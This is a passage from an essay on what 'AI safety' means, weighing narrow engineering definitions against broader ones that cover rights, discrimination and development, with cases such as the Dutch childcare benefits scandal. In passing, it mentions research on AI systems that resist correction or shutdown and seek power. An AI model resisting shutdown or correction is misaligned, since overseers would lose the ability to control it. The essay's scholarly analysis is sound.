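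His main example is the rule of law. Tasioulas wrote that it "traditionally" refers to formal and procedural requirements that enable people to comply with the law. Schliesser replies that A. V. Dicey, whom many English-speaking lawyers credit with the central formulation, started instead from a limit on power, that the state may punish people only for a distinct breach of law established before the ordinary courts. Schliesser argues that every starting point is a choice, and that people who disagree about politics will choose differently. He doesn't claim that Dicey's is the right one.

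He therefore expects accusations of conceptual inflation to shift an argument from its subject to the origin and proper use of words. This would give philosophers more work without settling the original dispute. Much of the argument about AI safety fits this description, with people spending a good deal of time debating who used the term first.

Schliesser also thinks that Tasioulas overlooks how strategic ambiguity can help people make peace, build coalitions or agree to disagree. Tasioulas may have recognised this by the time of the Bletchley summit, since one of his explanations for its language was that rival factions needed a neutral word.

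Schliesser cares about clarity, and he admits that he finds some uses of "violence" inflated. But when a commenter on his post questioned his argument, he replied that "marriage" had expanded in his lifetime to cover relationships it once excluded, and that he could not see what was wrong with that.

Tasioulas can accept the marriage example because he allows that a concept may legitimately take on new demands over time. In *The Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2016) even granted that people can use that phrase "without linguistic impropriety" for every value that law should promote, including charity and efficiency, so his complaint is not that the wider usage is bad English. A better test, which his argument seems to need, is whether the wider concept still serves a purpose that no other concept serves. "Marriage" passes because it refers to much the same legal relationship as before, now open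 to more couples, whereas "health" in the WHO's sense fails because it duplicates "wellbeing". The test reduces Schliesser's problem without removing it, since people can also disagree about a concept's purpose.

The term "safety" has one advantage over "the rule of law" because safety engineers have agreed on a technical definition and written it into industrial standards. Another reader, signing as John Q, observed that a community of speakers can turn an ordinary word into a technical term by agreeing on a precise definition, as physicists have done with "mass". Schliesser agreed that specialists can control such changes to some degree.

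But John Q also saw a danger in technical terms that have a pleasant ordinary meaning. A speaker can use the word loosely until somebody objects, then fall back on the technical definition. "Safe" could easily be used this way. A company could advertise a model as safe after testing it only for help with weapons, and the public would take the word to mean that the model won't harm them. This trick depends on having a narrow sense of safety, although critics usually call the broad sense the muddled one.

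### What a listener learns from "unsafe"

In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), the political scientist Giovanni Sartori explained more exactly how widening a concept can make it less informative. His colleagues had been applying terms developed for Western politics to a much larger range of countries, and he thought the terms were losing their content. He distinguished the cases a term covers from the properties it attributes to each case. A term that covers more cases tends to attribute fewer properties to each. If I tell you there is a bicycle in the hall, you know that it has two wheels and pedals. If I say "vehicle" instead, you know less about it, because the word covers many more things.

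Moving from "bicycle" to the more general term "vehicle" is legitimate, and Sartori called this climbing the ladder of abstraction. Conceptual stretching means extending a term to more cases without giving up any of its old properties, such as calling a lorry a "bicycle" and still expecting it to have pedals.

In the case of AI, it is easier to see the effect by looking at "unsafe" rather than "safe". Adding requirements to the definition of safe AI makes the label harder to earn. If a system really had all nine qualities in the General Assembly's 2024 definition, calling it safe would tell us a great deal. The loss is on the other side: the more ways there are to be unsafe, the less we learn when someone says that a system is. Here are three successively wider definitions, each with a case that it adds:

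| A system is unsafe if it poses an unacceptable risk of… | Case added | What "unsafe" still tells a listener |
|---|---|---|
| harm to health, property or the environment | A factory robot that could crush a hand | The system could injure someone or damage something, and engineers can estimate how often and how badly |
| the above, or discrimination or another rights violation | The welfare algorithm | The system could seriously wrong someone, but there may be no injury, and a low rate may be no excuse |
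| the above, or exclusion from the benefits of AI | An app that diagnoses crop diseases but works only in English | Someone is worse off than they might have been, perhaps without the system having done anything to them |

Under the third definition, the app is unsafe for a farmer who speaks only Swahili and has never installed it, even if it has never made a wrong diagnosis. She needs a Swahili translation. The normal response to an unsafe product is to withdraw it until somebody fixes it, which would not help her and would hurt the farmers who can use the app.

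An official who calls the app unsafe because it leaves people out is stretching the concept if he also demands the app's withdrawal, because that response doesn't fit this kind of case. If he means only that the app leaves people out, he is using a more general concept of safety and has to give up the demand for withdrawal.

A general concept can be useful because it lets one rule cover many cases. A council that wants to clear a street, for example, can write one rule about vehicles instead of separate rules for cars, vans and motorcycles. It is less clear that any useful rule applies to everything the broad sense of safety covers. "Test the system before releasing it" might work for both the robot and the algorithm. "Keep the risk at an acceptable level" applies easily to the robot, is doubtful for the algorithm and makes little sense for the app, whose problem is that it reaches too few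 people.

### Concept creep, including extinction

Sartori's argument shows what can go wrong with wider concepts in general. Fearnley and Habli give the fullest account of the evidence about "safety" in particular, borrowing the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam. One of Haslam's examples is bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggressive behaviour among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The concept then crept horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning, online abuse and the conduct of adults at work, and vertically, to milder cases such as single or unintentional acts.

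Showing that a concept has crept requires saying where it started, so Fearnley and Habli face Schliesser's objection too. They give three reasons for starting from safety science. Many researchers already describe AI safety as an extension or a special case of safety engineering. The engineering definition also appears in standards that industry and regulators rely on. And safety scientists largely agree on what the word means, so their definition is a clear point of comparison, which they openly choose partly for convenience. They concede that this is only the dominant definition in the field, and that systemic injustice may have been a peripheral concern of safety people before AI. This seems a reasonable answer to Schliesser, because they use the starting point to measure a change without claiming that everyone ought to return to it.

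Their first example of horizontal creep is systemic injustice. The UK's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI systems. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition of safety. Its own classification included upstream harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who help produce AI.

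The vertical creep mostly concerns mental health. Safety engineers have long worried about severe psychological injury, and about pilots who lose concentration because cockpit displays show too much at once. Some AI researchers now want safety tests to also cover users' emotional wellbeing, because people can become dependent on chatbots or feel worse after using them.

Fearnley and Habli also find vertical creep in the European Union's AI Act, quoting a ban on manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm". That wording comes from the 2021 draft. In the law passed in 2024, legislators wrote "significant harm" instead and explained in the preamble that this can include damage to financial interests. The final wording is therefore better evidence that lawmakers extended protection to new kinds of harm than that they lowered the threshold for psychological harm.

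Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep largely to the technology itself. A nuclear power station was a mostly closed system that failed in well-understood ways, so the people responsible for its safety could concentrate on a fairly definite set of accidents. A chatbot that holds personal conversations with millions of people can do kinds of harm that no reactor could. If they are right, this is a problem for Tasioulas, because it suggests that the new demands fall within safety. People may still be asking what harm a machine could do to them, but about a machine that can do more kinds of harm.

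Supporters of a broader concept of safety list two benefits. The first is more complete risk management, since engineers who look at a wider range of harms are more likely to notice how the harms interact and what trade-offs they involve. The second concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Under a broader concept, the writer of a safety case has to spell out which harms the argument covers, why they matter and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

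The second benefit, that writers have to be more specific, arises only when the word "safety" has become less specific. Someone who favours the narrow sense could therefore count this as a drawback of the broad one.

Fearnley and Habli describe several problems with a broad meaning of safety, including quarrels between factions and an overloaded discipline. Some researchers who work on safe and responsible AI also don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements behind much of the work on extinction. Fearnley and Habli think even an imperfect boundary between safety, ethics and governance may be worth keeping, because it helps settle who is responsible for what. They also mention "safetywashing", in which companies present general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

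They decline to say whether the creep has been progress or regress. They write that the concept could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue, but that a definition limited to traditional safety science could miss real and pressing harms. They ask researchers to state which meaning they are using. Their caution suits their evidence, because they show that institutions and researchers use "safety" in all these ways but do not measure how usage changed over time. They also have no comparison that could show whether the factions would have quarrelled anyway.

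Their other example of horizontal creep is existential risk, which undermines a common argument for narrowness. People who work on catastrophic risks sometimes speak as if "AI safety" originally meant preventing extinction and others later added bias and fairness. But both groups came to the term "safety" later than safety science did. The catastrophic-risk sense is original only if the history starts with one community of researchers in roughly the 2010s, the kind of convenient starting point Schliesser complains about. A researcher who wants to keep "safety" for catastrophic risks needs an argument that doesn't depend on who used the term first.

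### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, made such an argument to a journalist in March 2024. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), he says that the project of preventing AI from killing everyone and the project of getting banks to use it for fair loans should have different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". This argument does not depend on a pure original concept of safety, so it would hold even if Schliesser were right about everything.

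The two problems differ in the evidence available. A regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination can compare thousands of past loan decisions, find the pattern, order the bank to change its model and get compensation for the people it refused. The harm is serious, but society can learn from it. Human extinction has no past cases to study and would allow no second attempt, so researchers have to rely on theory and on tests of systems that have not yet caused it. The problems also require different expertise, and few people who understand discrimination law can also judge whether a model is likely to resist being shut down.

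The work of the two kinds of investigator overlaps somewhat, since both need access to the model and want to know why it produced a particular output. Even without this overlap, Yudkowsky's argument shows only that each problem needs its own name. The two can still share a general name, just as doctors distinguish a fracture from a tumour but call the treatment of either "medicine".

The dispute is really about which group gets the word "safety" for itself. The word was worth having in 2024, when, as Albergotti noted, the field was receiving huge public and private investment. Yudkowsky said his guess was that people who work on AI bias were trying to broaden any word used for efforts to prevent extinction, in order to stop those efforts. He thought most of them were scornful of extinction risk. The article contains no evidence for his guess.

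Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, made the milder suggestion that people be precise about their concerns, so that anyone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes". Applied evenly, this advice would also require his own side to say "extinction" or "biological weapons" where they now say "safety".

Albergotti compared AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, make sure that every product was safe and reduce carbon emissions, which would be too much for any single agency. He thought that the people guarding against biological weapons probably shouldn't also decide whether image generators reflect ethnic diversity, and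 that combining the two tasks would expose both to "toxic political discourse".

The comparison is convincing about workload and expertise, but it doesn't show that the word "safety" should be narrow. Preventing products from injuring their buyers, one item on his list, is clearly a safety task, but it isn't OSHA's job because American law gives it to other agencies. Legislators limited OSHA through its mandate, and a government could do the same for AI, using "safety" broadly while giving each institute a short list of tasks. In early 2024 the United States had not done so. According to Albergotti, its new AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

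The comparison also depends on the existence of another agency. An American worker who suffers discrimination loses nothing from OSHA's narrow remit, because she can complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Whether people wronged by AI have a similar alternative varies from country to country.

In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denied that anyone had expanded the term. She said that the academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams who did the foundational work had always defined it broadly, and that Britain had tried to narrow it with its AI Safety Institute. Her claim about Britain is hard to reconcile with the institute's list of safety-relevant properties, which included discrimination. She may have been thinking that the list was about "future societal harms", while the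 welfare claimant's problem already exists.

### Rights under their own name

The most serious objection to a narrow meaning is that it leaves people out. If governments hold summits, found institutes and spend money under the heading of safety, then defining safety to exclude discrimination means that this work will not help a welfare claimant who faces it. The usual reply is that rights have their own vocabulary and their own law, and that the law gives her more than any safety institute could.

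The EU AI Act, for example, addresses discrimination without calling it a safety problem. Its stated purposes include a high level of protection for "health, safety, fundamental rights", which it lists as separate items. It defines a "safety component" roughly as a part that protects people's health and safety or property, or that would endanger them if it failed, which is close to the engineering sense. The welfare algorithm would almost certainly count as high-risk under the Act, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Its developer would have to examine the training data for bias. The welfare office would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it, and the claimant could ask for an explanation of a decision against her. These particular duties do not apply yet.

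Although the Act names safety and fundamental rights separately, it handles them through the same procedure. Developers of high-risk systems must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in a single risk-management process, then reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". This applies an engineering method to rights. Tasioulas's fear that rights will become quantities for officials to balance has therefore partly come true, even though the law uses the vocabulary he would want. Ordinary discrimination law, which the Act leaves in place, protects the claimant better. For the most capable general-purpose models, legislators went further and grouped effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole" under one new heading, "systemic risk".

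The second example is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Countries outside Europe can join. Unlike the summit declarations, the convention binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, and they must provide remedies for violations.

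The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after the signing ceremony, fewer than five had done so. Before citing the convention, the claimant's lawyer would need to check that it is in force and that her country has ratified it, not just signed it.

The two instruments cover some of the concerns that a narrow safety agenda leaves out much better than others:

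| Concern | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in welfare decisions | Covered, as a high-risk use | Covered, for states that ratify once it is in force |
| Discrimination by employers and lenders | Recruitment and credit scoring are high-risk uses | Each state decides how to deal with private companies |
| Harm to users' emotional wellbeing | Mainly a ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Only if it amounts to a violation of rights |
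| Job losses and retraining | Not covered | Not covered |
| Access to AI in poor countries | Not covered | Not covered |

The reply that rights have their own law is a good one for the welfare claimant if she lives in the EU, despite the delay, but it is weaker elsewhere. Kenya and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither belongs to the EU or the Council of Europe. A claimant there has to rely on her country's constitution and on general human rights treaties, which were not written with algorithms in mind. Protection in Europe also has gaps, because the convention does not apply to national defence and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

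The reply that binding law already covers the problem fails almost completely for development. No treaty gives the Swahili-speaking farmer a claim to a crop-disease app that works in her language, and she cannot enforce the SDGs. People who want to keep development out of safety have to point instead to other political bodies, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or argue that her problem, however serious, should be left to aid budgets and software companies.

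## The case for counting violations of rights as safety failures

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Nobody was injured, so in the engineering sense of safety this was a serious injustice but not a safety failure. Supporters of the broad sense find that conclusion absurd because the software was plainly not safe for Williams. They think that excluding him from the definition is a political choice about whose safety counts.

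In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) asked, "safety for whom, and from what?" They thought people would rank the harms of AI differently depending on who they were. For example, deepfake pornography mostly harms women, and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly harm low-paid workers in poorer countries.

Someone who works on extinction risk could answer that a catastrophe would kill welfare claimants along with everybody else, so the catastrophic-risk sense of safety leaves nobody out. That is a fair answer to the question of who should be kept safe, but not to the question of what they should be kept safe from, because this sense of safety still doesn't count what happened to Williams.

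### The objections to Bletchley

The British government had a broad definition of AI safety. Its *AI Safety Summit*, an October 2023 introduction to the meeting, said that AI safety was "best considered as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". This included harms to individuals as well as nations, and economic harms as well as physical ones. But the government focused the summit on misuse and loss of control. The agenda therefore left out people whom an algorithm had wrongly deprived of benefits, even though the definition covered them.

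More than 100 organisations objected to what the summit left out, signing an open letter that called it "a missed opportunity", Computer Weekly reported. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the letter, and Amnesty International and Mozilla signed it. The campaign group The Citizens held a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety" in London two days before the official one. The group's director, Clara Maguire, accused the government of looking years ahead while ignoring the damage AI was already doing (*People's AI Summit Shares New Research*, 2023).

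Some of the summit's critics had taken part in it. CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), a statement by civil society participants, called for regulation of "well-established harms" and mentioned automated decisions about access to social benefits. A writer on the blog Crooked Timber (2023) listed people who had lost benefits through AI errors and refugees whose asylum claims had failed because of bad machine translation, and said that the summit's idea of safety left them out. The same writer said that the summit was looking hundreds of years into the future. That criticism is unfair, since the governments at Bletchley thought frontier risks were especially urgent.

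These critics complained about both who was invited to the meeting and what it covered. The open letter described a closed shop dominated by big technology companies, and Kate Bell of the TUC, also in Computer Weekly, was "hugely disappointed" that unions were excluded while employers and officials were already using AI to make life-changing decisions. Only the complaint about the meeting's subject concerns what safety means. It is separate from the complaint about invitations, because Britain could have invited unions to discuss bioweapons or executives to discuss welfare fraud algorithms.

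### Safety in its setting

The best-known statement of the case is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* that July. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, who had recently left the White House, noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They called the dominant technical research agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. They wrote that human rights, social justice and democracy were at stake, and that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

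Lazar and Nelson make a claim about method, that a system's safety should be judged in its setting, and a claim about values, that safety includes protecting human rights. The first is much easier to accept, since safety engineers already judge a factory robot in its setting. But an investigator could study the whole setting, including the managers, the laws and the training manuals, and still care only whether anyone got hurt, so Lazar and Nelson need a separate argument for the second.

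Nelson's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights doesn't clearly supply one. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) cites the Blueprint's first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", as an example of a broad approach to safety that addresses discrimination and bias. But the Blueprint lists protection from algorithmic discrimination separately, as the second of its five principles, and data privacy as the third. There would have been little need to do so if safety already covered them.

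The Ada Lovelace Institute offered more detail about what a broad definition would contain. Davies and Birtwistle sorted the harms of AI into four kinds and said that all of them could reasonably come under a global safety regime:

- **Accidental harms**, where a system fails or does something unexpected. They gave self-driving car crashes and discrimination in sifting job applications as examples.
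- **Misuse harms**, where somebody uses AI maliciously, for instance to generate misinformation.
- **Supply chain harms**, the institute's "upstream" harms under another name, which include environmental damage as well as poor labour practices.
- **Structural harms**, where AI changes social, political or economic systems, for example by concentrating market power.

There is a good argument for the first category. If a hiring program rejects women because of a flaw in its training data, a system has behaved in a way its makers did not foresee, as happens in many car crashes. Crashes are accepted as a safety matter, so it would be odd to call the hiring failure something else just because it damaged a career rather than a body. The supply chain category is less persuasive. If a mining company mistreats the people who dig up the metal for a well-made ladder, most of us would say that the company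 is behaving badly but the ladder is safe. Some safety specialists do extend the word this far, though. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) called safety in AI "an emergent and disputed concept" and argued that safe use has to go with safe creation.

Davies and Birtwistle also compared AI with medicines, air travel and food, where they said the idea of safety protects "core values that we care about". One of their examples was whether food will stay affordable. Affordability is important, but a price rise doesn't make food unsafe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) describes British regulators in these industries as having wide remits in which safety is one item. The rail and road regulator aims to improve "safety, value and performance", and the aviation authority looks after safety standards, value for money and the environment.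 These bodies are a good model for a powerful AI regulator, but they give little support to a broad meaning of "safety" because their remits list it separately from their other aims.

### What went wrong in real failures

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) took three problems from an influential 2016 technical paper, found real accidents that fitted them, and asked whether the paper's categories explained what had happened. The earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had defined an accident as a case in which designers have a task in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results".

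In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at her phone. Uber already had a way for managers to check operators' behaviour afterwards, but they "rarely did so". Raji and Dobbe report that federal investigators declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause, which slightly overstates the finding. According to Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, the investigators' "probable cause" was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car, and the company's culture increased the risk of such a lapse. On either account, Uber needed more than better pedestrian detection.

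In another case, a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson. Its developers could not get patient records for privacy reasons, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles, and Watson's advice was often too general to help doctors. It also failed to adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment after a trial that included only four lung cancer patients. The program closed before any doctor trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

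These cases are good evidence for studying more than the software, but weaker evidence for including rights, because the car killed someone and the cancer tool might have, so both are safety cases in the engineering sense. The exception is a lawsuit against Netflix, which had put subscribers' privacy at risk by using viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. This doesn't fit the 2016 definition of an accident very well, because Netflix was deliberately pursuing better recommendations while its customers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers shouldn't assume that designers mean well. This is an important step in the argument for including rights, since many rights violations involve systems that do roughly what somebody wanted.

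### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The welfare claimant in the earlier sections is invented, but the Netherlands has tens of thousands of real ones. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs through the tax authority. In 2013, after news reports about benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, politicians demanded tougher checks. The authority began using a risk classification model the same year.

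In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the model as a self-learning program that scored each application from 0 to 1. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. The officials received no explanation of why the model had selected an application, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what it was supposed to be.

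Parents under suspicion could lose their payments while officials investigated. Officials often demanded the entire year's benefit back for even a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. They refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and people lost homes, jobs and marriages.

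Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. About 70,000 parents eventually applied for redress, and the state recognised more than half of them as victims, with a minimum payment of €30,000 each.

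The algorithm was less responsible than many retellings suggest. Officials had been treating parents this way since about 2005, eight years before the model existed. Some of the worst cases came from a special anti-fraud team that investigated childcare agencies and cut off their customers as a group. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report concerned 232 families treated this way, and people rather than the model had chosen to target them. The rule about repaying everything came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. There seems to be no public count of how many victims the model selected.

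The law and the officials created most of the danger, and the model determined who was exposed to it. With an unbiased model, officials applying the same repayment rule would still have ruined parents over a missing signature, though fewer of those parents would have been foreign nationals. A fair repayment rule would have limited the cost of a minor mistake to a minor sum, but the biased model would still have subjected foreign parents to more checks than their neighbours, which is unlawful discrimination.

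Both sides can cite this scandal. Supporters of the broad sense of "safety" can correctly say that an engineer who tested only the model would have missed the disaster. Supporters of a narrow sense can say that "AI safety failure" is a strange name for a scandal in which legislators, judges and civil servants did most of the damage, and that using it might even deflect blame from them.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument

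*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the fullest philosophical defence of the broad sense of "safety". It defines AI safety as a field of research rather than a property of systems. Under its definition, called the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI.

They first argue that researchers would probably agree with this if asked but don't act as if they believe it. Many organisations in the field describe its purpose as avoiding catastrophes from future systems, which sidelines work on bias and privacy. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes theoretical work on why an intelligent machine might seek power.

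They then ask which concept of AI safety would be best, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. This method lets them avoid the dispute about who used the term first. They think a good concept should explain why the central research projects belong together and help reduce the harms of AI.

On the first test, they point out that most technical safety work involves experiments on existing models and isn't tied to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data, so a researcher who treats them as separate fields will miss the common cause. They also reject any definition of safety broader than harm reduction, because they can't see what the problems it covered would have in common.

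On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second and third to prevent less harm because they rule out some useful projects and experts before looking at their merits. They recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places.

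The argument about explanation is the better one. The second test nearly assumes its conclusion, because if the concept is meant to reduce harm, a field that aims to reduce harm will score well. It also compares an ideal version of the broad field with restricted rivals. In practice, people in a field that tries to cover everything have to rank a pathogen study against a study of biased loans, and they may do it badly.

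Violating someone's rights is also different from harming them. If a police force secretly reads a woman's messages and never uses them, it violates her right to privacy, but it is hard to say how she is worse off. A baker whose shop closes because a competitor uses AI to bake better bread is worse off, though nobody has violated his rights. The Safety Conception is based on harm, so it includes violations of rights only when they are harmful, along with many harms that have nothing to do with rights.

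### What researchers actually study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to settle part of the dispute by counting papers. They worried that equating safety with existential risk would exclude researchers who approach the subject differently, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures altogether.

They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They finished searching on 1 November 2023, which happened to be the first day of the Bletchley summit. The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow use, which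 left 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning wrong or unusual data that causes a system to make mistakes. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes work on making opaque systems understandable. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", covers work on systems that resist correction and the few papers that directly discuss extinction. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary technological safety.

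This is good evidence against the claim that AI safety research has always been about extinction. The size of the gap is less certain because, as the review acknowledges, it mostly left out preprints, company research and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

The review is poor evidence for including rights. Privacy turns up in two of the eight categories, but discrimination isn't a category at all, and most of the work is about accuracy, reliability and control. That may be partly because of the search terms, which would have missed a paper on racial bias in benefit decisions if it used the word "fair" but never "safe", "robust" or "aligned". The review shows that the field covers a broad range of engineering problems. For someone who wants safety to cover the Dutch parents, it shows only that "AI safety" already means more than preventing extinction.

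### Does "harm" include everything?

A critic can object that defining safety as preventing harm from AI is too broad, because almost anything AI does will harm somebody. The definition would cover translators losing their jobs, carbon emissions from data centres, and harms as minor as a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice about a haircut.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer this by listing what they exclude from safety. They leave out questions about who should hold power, and by what authority, as well as transparency valued for its own sake, because neither is mainly about harm. They exclude most work on accountability because it mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed. They also exclude research on how AI could help people flourish.

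The list shows that their definition isn't empty, but it doesn't help much with the translator, because losing a livelihood is a harm and they explicitly include economic harms. They can reply that a research field may study small harms as well as large ones, as medicine does. That reply works for a field, but less well for a declaration in which governments promise that AI systems will be safe, because an excellent translation program isn't unsafe just because it translates better than a person.

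Harding and Kirk-Giannini's exclusions also conflict with what other supporters of the broad sense want. Davies and Birtwistle count concentrated market power as a structural harm within safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) says that a safety regime should let people challenge harms and seek redress. A Dutch parent would probably care more about that than about anything else in this debate, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini mostly assign it to another field.

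Safety engineers have suggested stricter limits on what counts as a safety failure. Habli and McDermid set out five possible scopes for AI safety. They thought the broadest, which covers all ethical, social, political and economic harms, might overwhelm current methods. They preferred to count physical, psychological and environmental harms, and to include other harms only when they contribute to one of these. By this standard, a screening program that misses disease in patients with dark skin is unsafe, because missed disease is a physical harm. They found it harder to classify a sentencing program that makes racially biased recommendations.

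In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) would extend "safety" to psychological harm but not to systemic harms such as entrenched discrimination. They say that including systemic harms would create "intractable practical challenges" for identifying and assessing risks, and they would call a system that avoids these harms "ethical" instead of "safe".

Under either proposal, a parent driven to a breakdown by the Dutch authorities would be the victim of a safety failure, while one who coped well with the same treatment might not be. This seems the wrong test, because both parents suffered the same injustice. Fearnley and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to estimate the probability that an AI system will erode democracy, but discrimination in individual decisions is much easier to measure, because an auditor can count how often officials falsely accuse people in each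 group.

Human rights offer a better boundary than harm does. The treaties protect a limited set of interests, so a definition could count only physical harm and violations of recognised rights as safety failures. That definition would cover Williams and the Dutch parents but not the translator, because no treaty guarantees anyone a particular job against better competition. The boundary is sharper than "harm", and many governments have already accepted it, although the rights to health and to an adequate standard of living are broad and people keep proposing new rights.

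### The lawyers' version and the label

Human rights lawyers can make their case without mentioning safety, as Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng did in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* (2019). They argued that international human rights law already supplies a shared account of harm, obligations on states, expectations of companies, and ways to hold them responsible throughout the life of an algorithm. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, requires states to provide an effective remedy for violations and gives victims of unlawful arrest an enforceable right to compensation.

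Courts have applied such law to algorithms. In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a separate Dutch system that combined government data to find likely welfare and tax fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Later that year, the English Court of Appeal ruled against a Welsh police force over its use of live facial recognition. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but they held that the force had broken its equality duty by failing to check. This requirement is much like a safety engineer's demand for testing, and the court did not need to redefine safety to enforce it.

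The childcare scandal is the obvious counterexample. The Netherlands had ratified the treaties, the parents had a legal right not to suffer discrimination, and everybody knew which authority was responsible. The violations still continued for more than a decade, partly because the courts supported the officials. A remedy also depends on people finding out what has happened to them, and parents couldn't see their risk scores. A safety check before the model was used would not have depended on parents discovering the problem. That is probably the best practical reason to treat rights as a safety matter, though a law could require the same check under another name.

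Lazar, Nelson and the Ada Lovelace Institute hold both that human rights should govern how people build and use AI and that violations of those rights should be called safety failures. The first claim does not require the second, and some advocates would rather not use the safety label at all.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in *Scientific American*'s *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that regulation should start from how to protect people rather than from what a technology might do badly. She wanted an approach based on rights rather than risk, partly because companies at the summit had been so willing to sign up to the risk-based one. "It immediately set off red flags for me," she said. Her suspicion is reasonable, but companies also agree to sensible rules, so their willingness is weak evidence that the risk-based approach is flawed.

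Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, had a similar worry about Kamala Harris's speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit. Harris, then US vice-president, seemed to give critics of the Bletchley agenda what they wanted when she said that AI safety had to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) acknowledged the applause for her mention of current harms, but noted that she had still tied policy to "safe AI".

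The next day Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, addressed the ministers and executives at Bletchley. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she said she wanted to make "one simple point", which was about the power of a handful of companies over the economy and social institutions. She mentioned privacy and safety harms as results of those companies' business model. A regulator could make all their products safe, even in the broad sense, without reducing that power.

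## The case for including development goals

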